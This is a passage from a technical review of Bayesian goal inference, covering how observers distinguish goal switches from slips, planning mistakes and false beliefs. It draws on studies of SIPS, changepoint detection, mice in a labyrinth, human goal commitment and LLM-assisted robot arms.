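The supplement reports tests on simulated agents with imperfect plans in four environments. The table gives the share of cases in which each method ranked the true goal first after three quarters of the path, and the average computing time per step. Plan recognition here means a version of Ramirez and Geffner's method, which finds a new optimal plan for every goal at each step and penalises a goal if the agent's route to it has become longer than necessary. The softmax observer had an unrealistic advantage because the researchers used the test paths to choose which states it evaluated.

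| Environment (possible goals) | SIPS | Softmax observer | Plan recognition | Seconds per step, SIPS | Seconds per step, plan recognition |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Taxi journeys (3) | 0.67 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 2.3 | 7.7 |
| Gem maze (3) | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
| Spelling with blocks (5) | 0.97 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 4.4 | 39 |
| Attacks on computer servers (20) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 27 | 330 |

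Without that advantage, the softmax observer did no better than guessing in the gem maze and the server task because it could not finish calculating the values of so many states. It was right 92% of the time in the taxi task, which has far fewer states.

Plan recognition was more accurate than SIPS in all four environments, even though the simulated agents used the planner and settings that SIPS assumed. The main practical advantage of SIPS is speed. It also handles irreversible failures, which were impossible in most of these environments. If an agent wastes its only key, no plan for reaching its gem remains, so plan recognition can no longer identify that gem as the goal. SIPS still can, because a short-sighted agent might well have wasted the key. When five people planned the moves instead of simulated agents, SIPS ranked their goal first after three quarters of the path in 79% of gem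 mazes and 73% of spelling tasks.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) adds two other kinds of mistake to this planner. The agent has a small probability at each step of taking an action it didn't plan, such as dropping a block in the wrong place. It may also temporarily confuse its goal with a similar one. An agent that means to spell "pear" with lettered blocks might stack "paer", then notice the mistake and correct it.

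In this confusion, as in M2, the goal behind the agent's actions changes over time. But the temporary goal is a garbled version of the original, and the agent goes back to the original when it corrects itself, whereas an agent in M2 has no tendency to return to its old goal. M2 also couldn't infer that the agent was trying to spell "paer" unless "paer" was in its hypothesis set.

Alanqary and colleagues tested the model in two online experiments, paying participants more for giving the true goal a higher probability. In the first, 18 people whose answers passed the researchers' checks watched 16 agents in the gem maze. Some agents made no mistakes, some took a few wrong steps, some went back for a key they had ignored, and some used up their keys and could no longer reach the gem. In the second, 27 people each watched ten agents spell one of five words with blocks. Participants picked the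 most likely goal, or several if these seemed equally likely.

The full model's correlation with people's average judgments was 0.87 in the gem maze and 0.86 in the spelling task, higher than the correlations for the softmax model and for every version that left out one kind of mistake. In one gem maze, an agent used a key to open the first of two doors to the red gem and then could not open the second. People recognised at once that it wanted the red gem. The softmax model lowered the probability of red and raised that of yellow, the only gem the agent could still get without a key. When an agent stacked "paer", people inferred "pear", while the softmax model gave a higher probability to "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from there.

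The full model did not perform best on every kind of mistake. In the gem maze, models with only action errors did slightly better on paths with a few wrong steps. In the spelling task, the softmax model also did well when the agent had planned badly. Alanqary and colleagues suggest that this was because the agent had to undo only one or two moves, which could easily be mistaken for slips. A short-sighted plan is therefore hard to identify unless it takes the agent some way in the wrong direction.

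Participants were also asked whether the agent had made a mistake in the last two animations they watched. Nobody reported a mistake when there was none, and participants noticed 81% of mistakes in the gem maze and 70% in the spelling task. These answers are more direct evidence than goal ratings that people recognise mistakes. But the question itself suggested a mistake, and participants weren't asked whether the agent had changed its mind. They also identified action mistakes correctly only 20% of the time, so people can apparently infer a goal well without knowing exactly what went wrong.

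### Turning back after learning something new

All these planners know where everything is. Someone with a false belief can plan perfectly and still walk the wrong way, then turn round as soon as she discovers her mistake.

Suppose door A in the corridor leads to a red exit and door B to a blue one, and each door has a sign legible only from the next square. The observer knows which exit is where, but the woman may not. She takes four steps west from the middle, reads the sign on door A, then turns and takes two steps east. She may have wanted the blue exit all along and believed it was behind door A. Or she may have wanted the red exit, known where it was, and changed her mind just after reading the sign.

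To compare these histories, suppose she was equally likely to want either exit at the start, and there is a 0.1 chance that she has the doors the wrong way round. Let h again be the chance, after each action, that she switches to the other goal. She makes no slips in either history, so β cancels out, and the odds in favour of a false belief are

odds = 0.1 · (1 − h) / (0.9 · h)

At h = 0.01 the odds are 11 to 1 in favour of a false belief, and at h = 0.1 they are even. If she had turned after only two steps west, before she could read the sign, a false belief would have given her no reason to turn, and that explanation would have to treat her two steps east as slips. At β = 2 and h = 0.01, a switch would then be about 270 times more probable than a false belief. The observer therefore has to track what she could see as well as where she went.

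*Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) extends inverse planning with a model that infers an agent's beliefs, desires and perceptions together. In a well-known test case for such models, a man walks past a Korean food truck to check a second car park that he can't yet see, presumably because he hopes to find food he likes better. If he then comes back to the Korean truck, an observer who represents only destinations would see a goal switch, even though the man's preferences need not have changed.

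Pöppel and Kopp (2018), in *Satisficing Models of Bayesian Theory of Mind*, recorded people turning back after learning something. Their 122 participants moved a character through online mazes, completing 687 in total. In some mazes, participants knew the whole layout. In others, they had to find an exit of a particular colour among four that looked identical until they came into view. In still others, they could see the exit but otherwise only the three squares around them.

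One participant who was looking for an exit of a particular colour went to the one in the lower left, saw at the 34th action that it was the wrong colour, and turned away. She had to check all four exits before she found the right one. An observer who realised she might not know where her exit was would expect this, but one who assumed she knew would find it very surprising, because she would have had no reason to visit an exit and then leave it.

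Pöppel and Kopp measured surprise by the negative log-likelihood of each path. In mazes with four identical exits, surprise averaged 75.4 for an observer who assumed full knowledge and 50.9 for one who allowed for uncertainty about the exits. When participants had full knowledge, the values were 13.8 and 33.0, so allowing for uncertainty that participants don't have also makes predictions worse.

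They therefore designed an observer that starts by assuming full knowledge. When its total surprise passes a threshold, it adopts whichever assumption makes the path least surprising. Its average surprise over all mazes was 34.2, compared with 43.7 for a model that considered every combination of beliefs at each step, and it needed about a twentieth of the computing time. But it could be slow to reach the right assumption. For the participant who checked all four exits, it first adopted the wrong one and reached the right one only at about the 64th action, 30 actions after she had turned away from the first exit.

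Each participant had one goal per maze, and none of the observers allowed for a goal switch. The results therefore show that an observer should allow for ignorance, but they do not show how well it could distinguish a change of belief from a change of goal.

### What to expect after the turn

The path up to the turn can be the same under all these explanations, so the observer often has to wait for more evidence. Even the rest of the trip may not be enough, because with only two exits, a woman who has discovered her mistake and one who has changed her mind will both walk to the other door. The observer may have to see her make another trip, preferably from a different starting point.

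| Explanation of the turn | Rest of this trip | A later trip |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal switch | She goes to the new goal and doesn't resume the old one unless she switches again. | She heads for whichever goal she has then, with no particular reason to return to the turning point. |
| Errand | She goes on to her original destination after the stop. | If the errand is a regular one, she makes the same stop, even from a different start. |
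| Random slips | She soon resumes her original route. | She makes mistakes again, but in different places. |
| Planning mistake | She fetches what she needs and returns to where she got stuck. | She avoids the mistake in a familiar place, but may make a similar one in a new place. |
| False belief | She tries another place where the thing she wants could be. | She goes directly to where she found it last time. |

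## When and why goals change, and how the rate is learned

The observer needs h, the probability that the agent switches goals after any one action, to judge how likely a change of goal is compared with an errand, a mistake or a false belief. Most of the models so far treat h as constant, which keeps the arithmetic simple but commits the observer to a particular assumption about how long goals last.

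### What a constant rate assumes

If h is constant, the probability that a goal drives exactly d actions is

P(d) = (1 − h)ᵈ⁻¹ · h

Goal durations follow a geometric distribution with a mean of 1/h. At h = 0.1, the average goal lasts ten actions, but the most probable duration is a single action. More than a quarter of goals last three actions or fewer, and 12% last more than twenty. The time already spent on a goal doesn't affect how much longer it is expected to last, so a goal that has lasted thirty actions still has ten to go on average.

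Under this rule, h stays the same after a success, a failure or a new opportunity. The woman in the corridor is therefore as likely to give up on door A while walking towards it as after finding it locked or going through it.

### Changes with a trigger

The simplest repair is to let h depend on whether the agent has reached its goal:

h = h₁ if the agent has reached its goal, and h₀ if it hasn't

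Suppose the probability of switching goals is h₀ = 0.01 while the agent is still on its way and h₁ = 0.9 when it has just arrived. The agent then takes one step that is four times as probable under another goal as under the old one. The odds formula for deviations, h/(1 − h) · L, gives odds of a switch of 0.04 if the agent was still on its way, so the step was probably a slip. If the agent had just arrived, the odds are 36, and it almost certainly has a new goal.

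The observer can also use a table of transition probabilities, which lets the next goal depend on the last one. The table can record, for example, that an agent nearly always goes to the triangle after visiting square S. The switching-goal model, M2, cannot represent this pattern because it draws each new goal from a fixed prior.

More generally, the chance of a change can depend on the agent's state s, so the observer needs P(new goal | old goal, s). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency* (Ke, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse that has just drunk from a water port. While it is near the port, it will probably look for something else, but once it is far away, some time has probably passed and it may be thirsty again.

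An agent may also switch because another goal has become more attractive. One simple way to express this is

h = 1 / (1 + exp(c − Δ))

where Δ is the value of the new goal minus the value of the old one, and c is how large that advantage has to be before the agent is as likely to switch as not. In the corridor, where each step costs 1, Δ is the distance to the old door minus the distance to the new one. With c = 4.6, h is 0.01 when the doors are equally far away, 0.07 when the new door is two steps nearer, and 0.80 when it is six steps nearer. After the woman has taken three steps west, door A is two steps away and door B is eight, so h falls to about 1 in 40,000. An observer with this model would look for another reason if she turned round, such as something she had just learned.

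Some triggers build up over time. In *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026) simulated an agent that heads for one corner of a small grid and counts the barriers it meets. Its probability of giving up is 0.15 times the count, capped at 0.9. When it gives up, it heads for the opposite corner and the count returns to zero. If the agent can give up only when it meets a barrier, the chance that it has kept its goal is 0.85 after one barrier, 0.33 after three and 0.03 after five. To predict the switch, an observer needs to know the barrier count as well as the agent's position and current goal.

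### Goals with a typical duration

Explicit-duration models, also called semi-Markov models, give each goal its own distribution of durations. From this the observer can work out the hazard, which is the chance that a goal ends now if it has lasted until now:

H(d) = P(duration = d) / P(duration ≥ d)

Suppose a goal always lasts between 8 and 12 actions, with each length equally likely. The mean is again 10, but the hazard is zero for the first seven actions, then 1/5, 1/4, 1/3, 1/2 and 1. If the agent takes a step after three actions that is four times as likely under another goal as under its current one, the step must be a slip, because the goal cannot have changed yet. If it takes the same step after ten actions, the odds of a switch are 2 to 1. With a constant hazard h of 0.1, the odds are 0.44 in both cases.

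A duration model requires the observer to keep a separate probability for every combination of goal and elapsed time. How long an agent keeps a goal also often depends on how far away the goal is. Someone walking to a door twenty steps away will keep that goal for about twenty steps, and a model with a completion trigger already predicts this. A duration model is more useful for hunger, fatigue or boredom, which can end a pursuit anywhere.

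### Tracking the time since the last change

A related method in statistics tracks the run length, which is the time since the process generating the data last changed, instead of a list of goals. In *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, Adams and MacKay (2007) compute a probability for every possible run length. With each new observation, the run length either grows by one or, if the run has ended, drops to zero. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) writes the update as a sum, over all previous run lengths, of the product of three factors: the chance of moving from that run length to the new one, which comes from the hazard; the probability of the latest observation given the run so far; and the probability of that run length beforehand.

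The earlier example of five steps towards A and then two towards B, with γ = 0.2, shows what this adds. A new run begins each time a goal is drawn, even if the same goal is drawn again.

| The current run began at | Probability after step 5 | Probability after step 7 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Step 1 | 0.57 | 0.12 |
| Steps 2 to 4 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| Step 5 | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Step 6 | – | 0.45 |
| Step 7 | – | 0.23 |

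With a constant hazard, summing the goal probabilities over all run lengths gives exactly the same belief about the current goal as M2's filter. Tracking run lengths also allows the hazard to rise or fall with the length of the run, which turns the method into a duration model, and allows the observer to estimate other things from scratch for each run, such as how noisy the agent is.

The standard version needs two adjustments before it can handle goals. *Unsupervised Change Point Detection for heterogeneous sensor signals* (2023) points out that it assumes the observations within a run are independent and come from the same distribution. Steps towards a door break this assumption because the best direction depends on where the agent is, so the observer has to use the planner's probabilities for each position instead. The list of possible run lengths also grows with every step. *Online Changepoint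 Detection on a Budget* (2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to discard the least probable run lengths.

An abrupt change in movement does not always mean a change of goal. Bowman and Zhang (2025), in *Human Motion Intent Inferencing in Teleoperation Through a SINDy Paradigm*, studied 600 recorded hand movements by 25 people controlling a robot at a distance. Their model separates smooth drift from sudden jumps, estimates how often jumps occur, and treats unusually large ones as signs of a new goal. The method needs no list of goals, but it assumes that jumps are purposeful. Someone who jerks their hand back to correct a slip also produces a jump, and in 360 of the 600 recordings the task had only one goal.

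### How firmly people hold to their goals

People give up a goal less readily than an efficient planner would. In *Intention beyond desire*, Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) asked 50 students to steer a hungry character across a 15-by-15 grid to either of two equally good restaurants in as few steps as possible. The students knew that random drift would sometimes push the character off course. In the last trial, the drift was deliberate. As soon as a student took the first step that favoured one restaurant, the program moved the character one square the other way.

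The restaurants had been equally far away, so this drift left the original choice two steps further away than the alternative. Of the 50 students, 35 still went to their original choice. None did in 50 simulations of an MDP agent, which plans afresh from each position. No student reported noticing anything unusual about the last trial. In 41 cases, an earlier, random drift had left a student equally far from both restaurants. The students kept their original choice in 30 of these cases, while the simulated agents were split evenly.

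Two extra steps are few on a journey of about ten, so the experiment shows that people resist changing goals but not how many extra steps they would take to avoid it. The results also don't fit the formula with Δ very well if everyone has the same c. Students switched in 27% of cases when the restaurants were equally far away and in 30% when the alternative was two steps nearer, although the formula predicts a clear increase. The samples are small, but perhaps some students chose again after any disruption and others carried on.

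The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in 1987 that this resistance is part of what an intention is. People have limited time to think, so reopening every decision at every step would waste the thinking they have already done. Settled intentions also make people predictable, so others can coordinate with them and they can plan their own later actions. His account allows people to reconsider when something important changes. It explains why h should be low when nothing important has changed, without implying that it should be zero.

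Commitment also grows as people get closer to finishing. *Goal commitment is supported by vmPFC through selective attention* (Holton, Grohn and colleagues, 2024) describes a task in which 30 people filled a net with octopus, crab or fish. The net could hold only one kind, so changing to another meant losing everything in it, and only full nets earned a reward. The amounts on offer drifted from turn to turn and occasionally jumped. Holton and colleagues compared people's choices with those of a model that simulates future offers and picks whichever kind should fill the net soonest. People stayed with their current catch longer than the model did, and this bias increased as the net filled.

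People in this task might switch because their current catch became scarce, which Holton and colleagues call frustration, or because another became plentiful, which they call temptation. Both affected people's choices less as the net filled, but the effect of temptation fell faster. In a side task that had no effect on their catch, people with a stronger bias towards persisting also remembered the screen position of their current target better than that of the alternatives. In a separate group of 26 patients with brain damage, those with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, were less committed and did better at the task.

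People may have been reluctant to switch because they would lose the contents of the net, so *Building momentum* (Aenugu and O'Doherty, 2025) used a game in which players who switched kept their progress. Participants collected sets of seven tokens, could move between three sets at any time, and scored only for complete sets. In each block of 30 rounds, one set had a better chance of yielding tokens than the other two. Participants chose the set with the most progress more often than the set with the best chance, and they completed fewer sets than an agent that estimated how soon it could finish each one. Telling participants how much the chances differed, but not which set was best, reduced this bias without removing it.

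Aenugu and O'Doherty explain the choices with a value they call momentum, which is progress multiplied by the current rate of progress. Suppose one set has five of its seven tokens and a 0.2 chance of gaining another each round, while a second set has one token and a 0.8 chance. The first will take ten more rounds on average and the second 7.5. But the first has a momentum of 0.14 and the second 0.11, so someone who follows momentum will stay with the slower set.

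### What commitment implies for the observer's prior

An observer of people should therefore start with a low h and lower it further as they approach their goal. A setback should raise h more than the appearance of a better option does, particularly late in the pursuit. In the restaurant game, an observer who knows only that a drift has just brought the other restaurant two steps nearer should still give the original one a probability of about 0.7. An observer who assumes that agents are efficient would give the original a probability near zero, and would then have to treat most students' next steps as mistakes.

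A second correction comes from the token game, where participants who left the set with the most progress often returned to it. Agents in M2 lack this tendency. When predicting what someone will do next, an observer should therefore give more weight to a job the person left half-finished than to an untouched one, at least if the earlier work is still there.

These three experiments used short games with small rewards and goals that meant little to the participants outside the games, so they support the direction of these adjustments better than any particular value of h. They also measured only how much people persist with their own goals. Onlookers may expect less persistence, since the values of γ fitted to people's ratings in the maze experiments imply far more switching.

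### Learning the rate from examples

An observer who could see each change of goal could estimate h, the probability of a change per action, by counting. If their prior were equivalent to having seen one change in ten actions, and they then saw two changes in fifty more, their estimate would be (1 + 2)/(10 + 50) = 0.05.

The observer can't see goal changes directly, so it estimates their number by adding up the probability of a change at each step. In the seven-step example, with h set at 0.1, smoothing gives a probability of 0.47 that the goal changed between steps 5 and 6, 0.13 between steps 6 and 7, and 0.12 between steps 4 and 5. The probabilities for all six gaps add up to 0.81 expected changes. Dividing by six gives a new estimate for h of 0.14, and the observer can then repeat the smoothing with this value. Alternating between inferring the hidden states and updating the parameters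 is called expectation–maximization, or EM. Seven steps are far too few for a reliable estimate, but the same procedure works on thousands.

The example assumes that the observer knows the goals. Researchers who study animals usually don't, so they have to learn the goals and the transition rates together from unlabelled recordings. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which represents each goal as a reward map that assigns a value to each place or action. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023) contrasts an earlier method, which blends several maps in smoothly varying proportions, with its own, in which the animal switches between separate intentions according to a Markov chain. *Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies such discrete intentions to people deciding how much to contribute to a shared fund.

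Learning the rewards as well brings back the ambiguity that Armstrong and Mindermann described. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that when the reward changes over time, this ambiguity can arise at every time step, and addresses it by looking for the explanation with the fewest switches. This preference for persistent goals comes from the observer rather than the data.

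### Finding the goals of mice in a labyrinth

Ke and colleagues call their method SWIRL. They tested it on recordings of ten thirsty mice that moved freely through a dark labyrinth for seven hours. The labyrinth has 127 junctions and end points. One end point supplied water, but at most once every 90 seconds. The researchers divided the recordings into 238 sequences of 500 moves, trained the model on 80% of them and tested it on the rest. The estimation works as follows:

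1. The researchers choose the number of hidden modes, each with its own reward map, and set starting values for the maps and the transition probabilities.
2. For each mode, the program works out the value of every action under the current reward map and turns these values into action probabilities with the softmax rule.
3. A forward–backward pass through each sequence gives the probability of each mode at each move, and of each pair of successive modes.
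4. The program adjusts the reward maps to make the observed moves more probable. A move counts towards each map in proportion to the probability that the mouse was in that mode.
5. It adjusts the transition probabilities to match the inferred changes of mode. These probabilities depend on the mouse's position as well as on its current mode.
6. It repeats steps 2 to 5, usually 50 to 100 times.

With three modes, the model learned one map that rewarded reaching the water, one that rewarded going to the entrance, and one that rewarded exploring elsewhere, without being given the location of the water or the entrance. The best version let mode transitions depend on position, and let rewards depend on the previous position as well as the current one. In that version, visits to the water port came near the end of water-seeking stretches and visits to the entrance usually came at the end of homeward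 ones, as expected if reaching a goal triggers a switch. Versions without these dependencies predicted the unseen sequences less well and switched modes rapidly in ways that were hard to interpret.

The mice's true goals are unknown, so Ke and colleagues also simulated an agent that alternated between water and home. Only the versions of the method with position-dependent transitions recovered its goals reliably. This test supports the method more directly than the labyrinth data do, although the simulated agent followed the kind of transition rule that the method assumes.

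A trigger that matters in one setting may not matter in another. For recordings of mice in an empty arena, Ke and colleagues defined the state as the current type of behaviour, such as sniffing or grooming, so position had no role. Letting transitions depend on this state again improved predictions, but letting rewards depend on the previous state made them worse. They suspect that the way they prepared the data blurred the timing.

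SWIRL represents the past by treating each combination of recent positions as a separate state, so the computation required grows quickly as more positions are included. Two positions in the labyrinth already give 127² = 16,129 combinations. Sheng and colleagues instead assign probabilities to the intentions with a recurrent neural network, which updates a summary of the whole path after each move. They report a log-likelihood of −0.65 on unseen sequences from the same labyrinth data, compared with −0.73 for SWIRL. But their network also receives the current action as input when it assigns probabilities to the intention behind that action. This could make the action easier to explain, so the higher score may not mean that the method predicts mice's behavior better.

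Their simulated agent with the barrier count is a cleaner test of whether history matters, because its rule is known. The network's inferred switches followed the growing count, and the network recovered the agent's values after the agent gave up better than a memoryless Markov chain did, though the Markov chain came close in log-likelihood. Because goal changes are rare compared with the steps between them, a model can predict most actions well while being wrong about why the goal changes.

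### Choosing the number of goals

These methods find reward maps without labels, but someone has to choose how many. Ke and colleagues tried two to five modes in the labyrinth. Predictions stopped improving beyond four, but the fourth mode mainly split exploring into two similar maps, so they reported three. Sheng and colleagues tried one to six, both in the labyrinth and on recordings of people operating a robot arm. The table gives the log-likelihood of unseen sequences, where values closer to zero are better.

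| Number of intentions | Labyrinth | Robot arm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | −0.87 | −2.52 |
| 2 | −0.76 | −1.81 |
| 3 | −0.65 | −1.43 |
| 4 | −0.59 | −1.17 |
| 5 | −0.55 | −0.97 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.82 |

The scores were still rising at six categories in both cases. Sheng and colleagues chose three for the labyrinth, partly to allow comparison with SWIRL, and four for the robot arm, which they named approaching or departing, grasping, carrying and idling. With five or more, the stretches became very short and the new categories captured brief adjustments of the gripper.

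The choice of goals in the model affects the switch rate. A mouse that wanders from one part of the labyrinth to another has changed its goal only if the model divides exploring into two modes. Similarly, someone who reaches for a cup, grasps it and carries it to the table has switched goals twice if the model treats each step as a separate goal, but has pursued a single goal if it treats the whole sequence as one. An estimate of h therefore means little without the list of goals that the observer used to obtain it.

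## Goals that cannot be listed in advance and evidence from language

An agent may switch to a goal that the observer never thought of. Bayes' rule divides a total probability of 1 among the goals in the hypothesis set, so one of them always ranks as the most probable, even when none of them explains what the agent is doing.

### When the new goal is missing from the list

Suppose an agent is crossing a large open square. The observer considers three goals: A to the west, B to the north and C to the east. At each step, the agent moves towards its goal with probability 0.85 and in each of the other three directions with probability 0.05. The switch probability γ is 0.15, so with three goals, the chance that the goal changes after each step is 0.1. The agent takes five steps west, then turns south towards door D, which the observer doesn't know about.

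A step south has probability 0.05 under all three goals, so it doesn't favour any of them. In the switching-goal model, M2, belief in A falls from 0.99 to 0.68 after four steps south and to 0.46 after ten, exactly as it would if the agent had disappeared behind a screen. In the fixed-goal model, belief in A stays above 0.999 however far south the agent walks, and an observer who also estimates β would conclude that the agent is very noisy.

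M2 can also infer switches that never happened. If D is in the north-east and the agent gets there by alternating steps north and east, the steps north fit B and the steps east fit C. After a few steps, the most probable goal changes with every step, and each time its probability is roughly 0.8, even though the agent has had only one goal since it turned.

The warning sign is a low denominator in Bayes' rule, which is the probability the observer gave to a step before seeing it. This probability is about 0.76 for the later steps west and 0.05 for each step south. The final beliefs add up to 1 whatever this probability is, so an observer who looks only at them will miss the warning.

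One remedy is to add "none of these" to the hypothesis set. This hypothesis needs its own likelihood, and the simplest choice is to assume that an agent with an unlisted goal is equally likely to step in any direction. In the table, "none of these" has a prior of 0.1 and each listed goal has a prior of 0.3.

| Movements so far | Three goals only: A | With "none of these": A | "None of these" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
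| Five steps west | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| … then one step south | 0.89 | 0.81 | 0.10 |
| … two steps south | 0.81 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| … three steps south | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.70 |
| … four steps south | 0.68 | 0.07 | 0.89 |

After three steps south, the observer can tell that the list is incomplete. The remedy works less well on the path to the north-east, where the probability of "none of these" levels off at about a third, below that of whichever listed goal fits the latest step. "None of these" assumes random movement, which poorly describes an agent heading for a definite place. Even when "none of these" is the most probable option, the observer still has to work out which goal to add.

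### How a particle filter loses the right goal

A longer list makes it less likely that a goal is missing, but the observer has to plan a route to every goal on it. A particle filter saves work by tracking a limited number of guesses, called particles:

1. It draws a fixed number of guesses from the prior. Several guesses can hold the same goal.
2. Before each action, it lets each guess change its goal with the probability of a switch.
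3. After the action, it multiplies the weight of each guess by the probability of that action under the guessed goal.
4. It rescales the weights to add up to 1. The belief in a goal is the total weight of the guesses that hold it.
5. It resamples, drawing a new set of guesses from the old one in proportion to their weights. Strong guesses get copied and weak ones disappear.

Resampling concentrates computation on plausible goals, but it can remove all other goals from the filter. After the agent takes many steps towards A, all 20 guesses in a small filter may have A as the goal. If the agent then switches to B, a filter without step 2 can never recover. It multiplies all the weights by the same small number and rescales them, so the belief in A stays at 1.

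Step 2 solves this only when there are few goals. With 200 equally likely goals and a 0.1 chance of a change, about two of the 20 guesses change at each step, and each has a 1 in 199 chance of landing on the right goal, so the filter would take about 100 steps on average to find it. If each step is 17 times as probable under the new goal as under the old one, as in the square, an exact filter would assign the new goal a higher probability than the old one after three steps.

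The usual fix is to propose new goals that fit the agent's latest actions. If one proposal in four is right and the filter makes two per step, the average wait for the right goal falls to 2.3 steps. The filter must divide the weight of each new guess by the probability of proposing it, or a goal would seem more probable merely because the method proposes it often.

### Guessing any English word

In *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024) used fresh goal proposals to model how people come up with possible goals. They extended Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), the particle filter for agents with limited planning. In their version of the block-spelling task, the observer knew only that the goal was an English word of three to eight letters. Depending on the available blocks, 145 to 807 words were possible.

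The model proposes goals based on the subgoals that the agent has already reached, which in this case are partly spelled words. When the agent puts "i" on top of "nk", a program that has learned which letters tend to occur together might suggest "pink". The model checks each suggestion by inverse planning. If the agent next puts "t" on top of "p", "pink" becomes much less probable, because an agent spelling "pink" would have no reason to cover the letter it needs. A method that only completes partial words would still suggest "pink".

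The researchers recruited 100 people, each of whom watched 8 of 16 scenarios and typed in as many guesses as they liked. A correct guess earned 10 cents divided by the number of guesses, so each extra guess reduced the payment. Some scenarios contained misleading early moves, and others had an uncommon word as the goal.

The table compares the model against exact inference over every possible word and against the proposals alone. Overlap (intersection over union) measures how similar each method's guesses are to people's, where 1 means identical.

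| Method | Overlap with people | Probability of the true word | Seconds per action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exact inference | 0.31 | 0.15 | 7.3 |
| Open-ended SIPS, two guesses | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| Proposals only, two guesses | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.0004 |

Open-ended SIPS matched people best, but only slightly, and the researchers had tuned the models to the same people's guesses. Two halves of the human group overlapped by 0.44, so the model also fails to capture something that people share. It is much faster than exact inference, but its advantage in accuracy is less certain because another set of runs with two guesses gave the true word a probability of only 0.15.

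People's hypothesis sets were incomplete too. When the word was "chump", most participants didn't think of it until the last step, whereas exact inference gave it a noticeable probability two steps earlier. The model with two guesses usually missed it as well. People also kept misleading early guesses longer than versions of the model with many particles did. They may have been even slower to drop them than the results suggest, because the researchers excluded 139 of the 800 responses in cases where the participant had only added guesses and never removed any.

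The agent's goal never changes in this model or in the experiment. The observer can propose a new word late, but the model scores that word on the agent's whole path, as though the agent had wanted it from the start. After a real switch, the new word would have the same problem as in the fixed-goal model, because evidence from the steps after the switch would first have to outweigh evidence from all the steps before it. To follow a changing goal, the filter therefore has to propose when the goal began as well as what it is.

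### A robot arm that updates its list of goals

In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, Fu, Xu and colleagues (2026) let both the goal and the list of possible goals change. They studied shared autonomy, in which a person steers a robot arm with a joystick while the robot helps. The proposed goals come from a large language model (LLM), a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

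The LLM receives a written description of the scene and a history of the goals that the user has completed or the robot has rejected. Several copies of the request run in parallel, and each returns a goal in the form of an action and an object, such as opening the oven. The program groups proposals that mean the same thing, then estimates how much of the range of likely goals it has covered:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once) / (total number of proposals)

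It stops when coverage reaches 0.95 and drops the goals that came up only once. For example, 40 proposals might include 22 for opening the oven, 16 for picking up the sponge and two for other goals that each came up once. Coverage is then 0.95, and opening the oven starts with a weight of 22/38 and picking up the sponge with 16/38. The list is longer when the situation makes more goals plausible.

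The robot then compares the user's joystick input with the movement that would serve each goal, and raises the weight of goals whose movements point in a similar direction to the input. It caps every weight at 0.95, which, like the floor in M2, keeps it from becoming too certain of one goal to switch to another.

The robot withholds help in two cases. It leaves full control to the user until one goal has a weight above 0.8, and even then it contributes only a tenth of the movement, so the user can easily override it. It also selects no goal if the user's input is more than 90 degrees away from the movement for every goal on the list. The LLM takes this mismatch into account when it next proposes goals.

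The second rule catches only clear mismatches. In the square, a step south is at exactly 90 degrees to the directions of A and C, so it would not trigger the rule even though it leads toward none of the three goals. The more widely the listed goals are spread out, the fewer movements point away from all of them.

Twelve people did household tasks with the system, with unassisted control, and with two other kinds of assistance. One was CASPER, which also uses a language model to guess goals but commits to a single guess and carries it out. The other was SAPS, whose users told the robot their goal aloud. When the robot started with relevant skills, Fu and colleagues' method succeeded more often and took less total time than CASPER and SAPS. On tasks for which it had no skills, users had to do everything themselves the first time, but by the third attempt all of them succeeded, compared with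 about 67% with SAPS. Success rates and total times were similar to those for unassisted control, but people spent less time operating the joystick. Eleven of the twelve preferred the new method.

These results support the system as a whole more than its handling of goals. The system differs from CASPER in both how it proposes goals and how gently it helps, so the comparison can't show how much each contributes. The study also didn't measure how quickly the robot noticed when someone gave up a goal halfway.

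### Messages as evidence of a goal

What people say can also reveal their goals, and inverse planning can treat a message as one more action that serves a goal. If u is the message and a stands for the person's movements, the observer computes

P(g | u, a) ∝ P(g) · P(u | g) · P(a | g)

The new term, P(u | g), is the utterance likelihood, the probability that someone with goal g would say u in this situation. A language model can supply it, because it assigns a probability to each piece of a text given what came before. With the goal in the prompt, the log-likelihood of the message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its pieces:

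log P(u | g) = Σ log p(uₖ | u₁, …, uₖ₋₁, g, context)

In an early test, *Inferring the Goals of Communicating Agents from Actions and Instructions* (Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2023) used a small version of GPT-3, a language model from 2020. In a two-player version of the gem maze, a person and a robot worked together to reach one of four gems. For each gem, the program worked out the best joint plan, picked out the robot's important steps, such as unlocking a door, and used GPT-3 to estimate how probable the person's instruction was as a request for those steps.

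In one maze, the person asks the robot to unlock the blue door. The request doesn't mention a gem, but it makes the yellow and blue gems more probable goals, because the person could reach the green gem without help and would have asked for the red door to get the red gem.

The researchers compared the model with the judgments of 120 people, half of whom saw the instructions. The correlation was 0.96 with instructions and 0.93 without. The instructions mattered most at the start, when they raised the average probability of the true goal from 0.25 to 0.64 in the model and from 0.23 to 0.51 in people's judgments. By the end, the movements had revealed the goal, and the instructions made almost no difference. Each team had one goal throughout, and the person spoke only once, before anyone moved.

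### From observer to assistant

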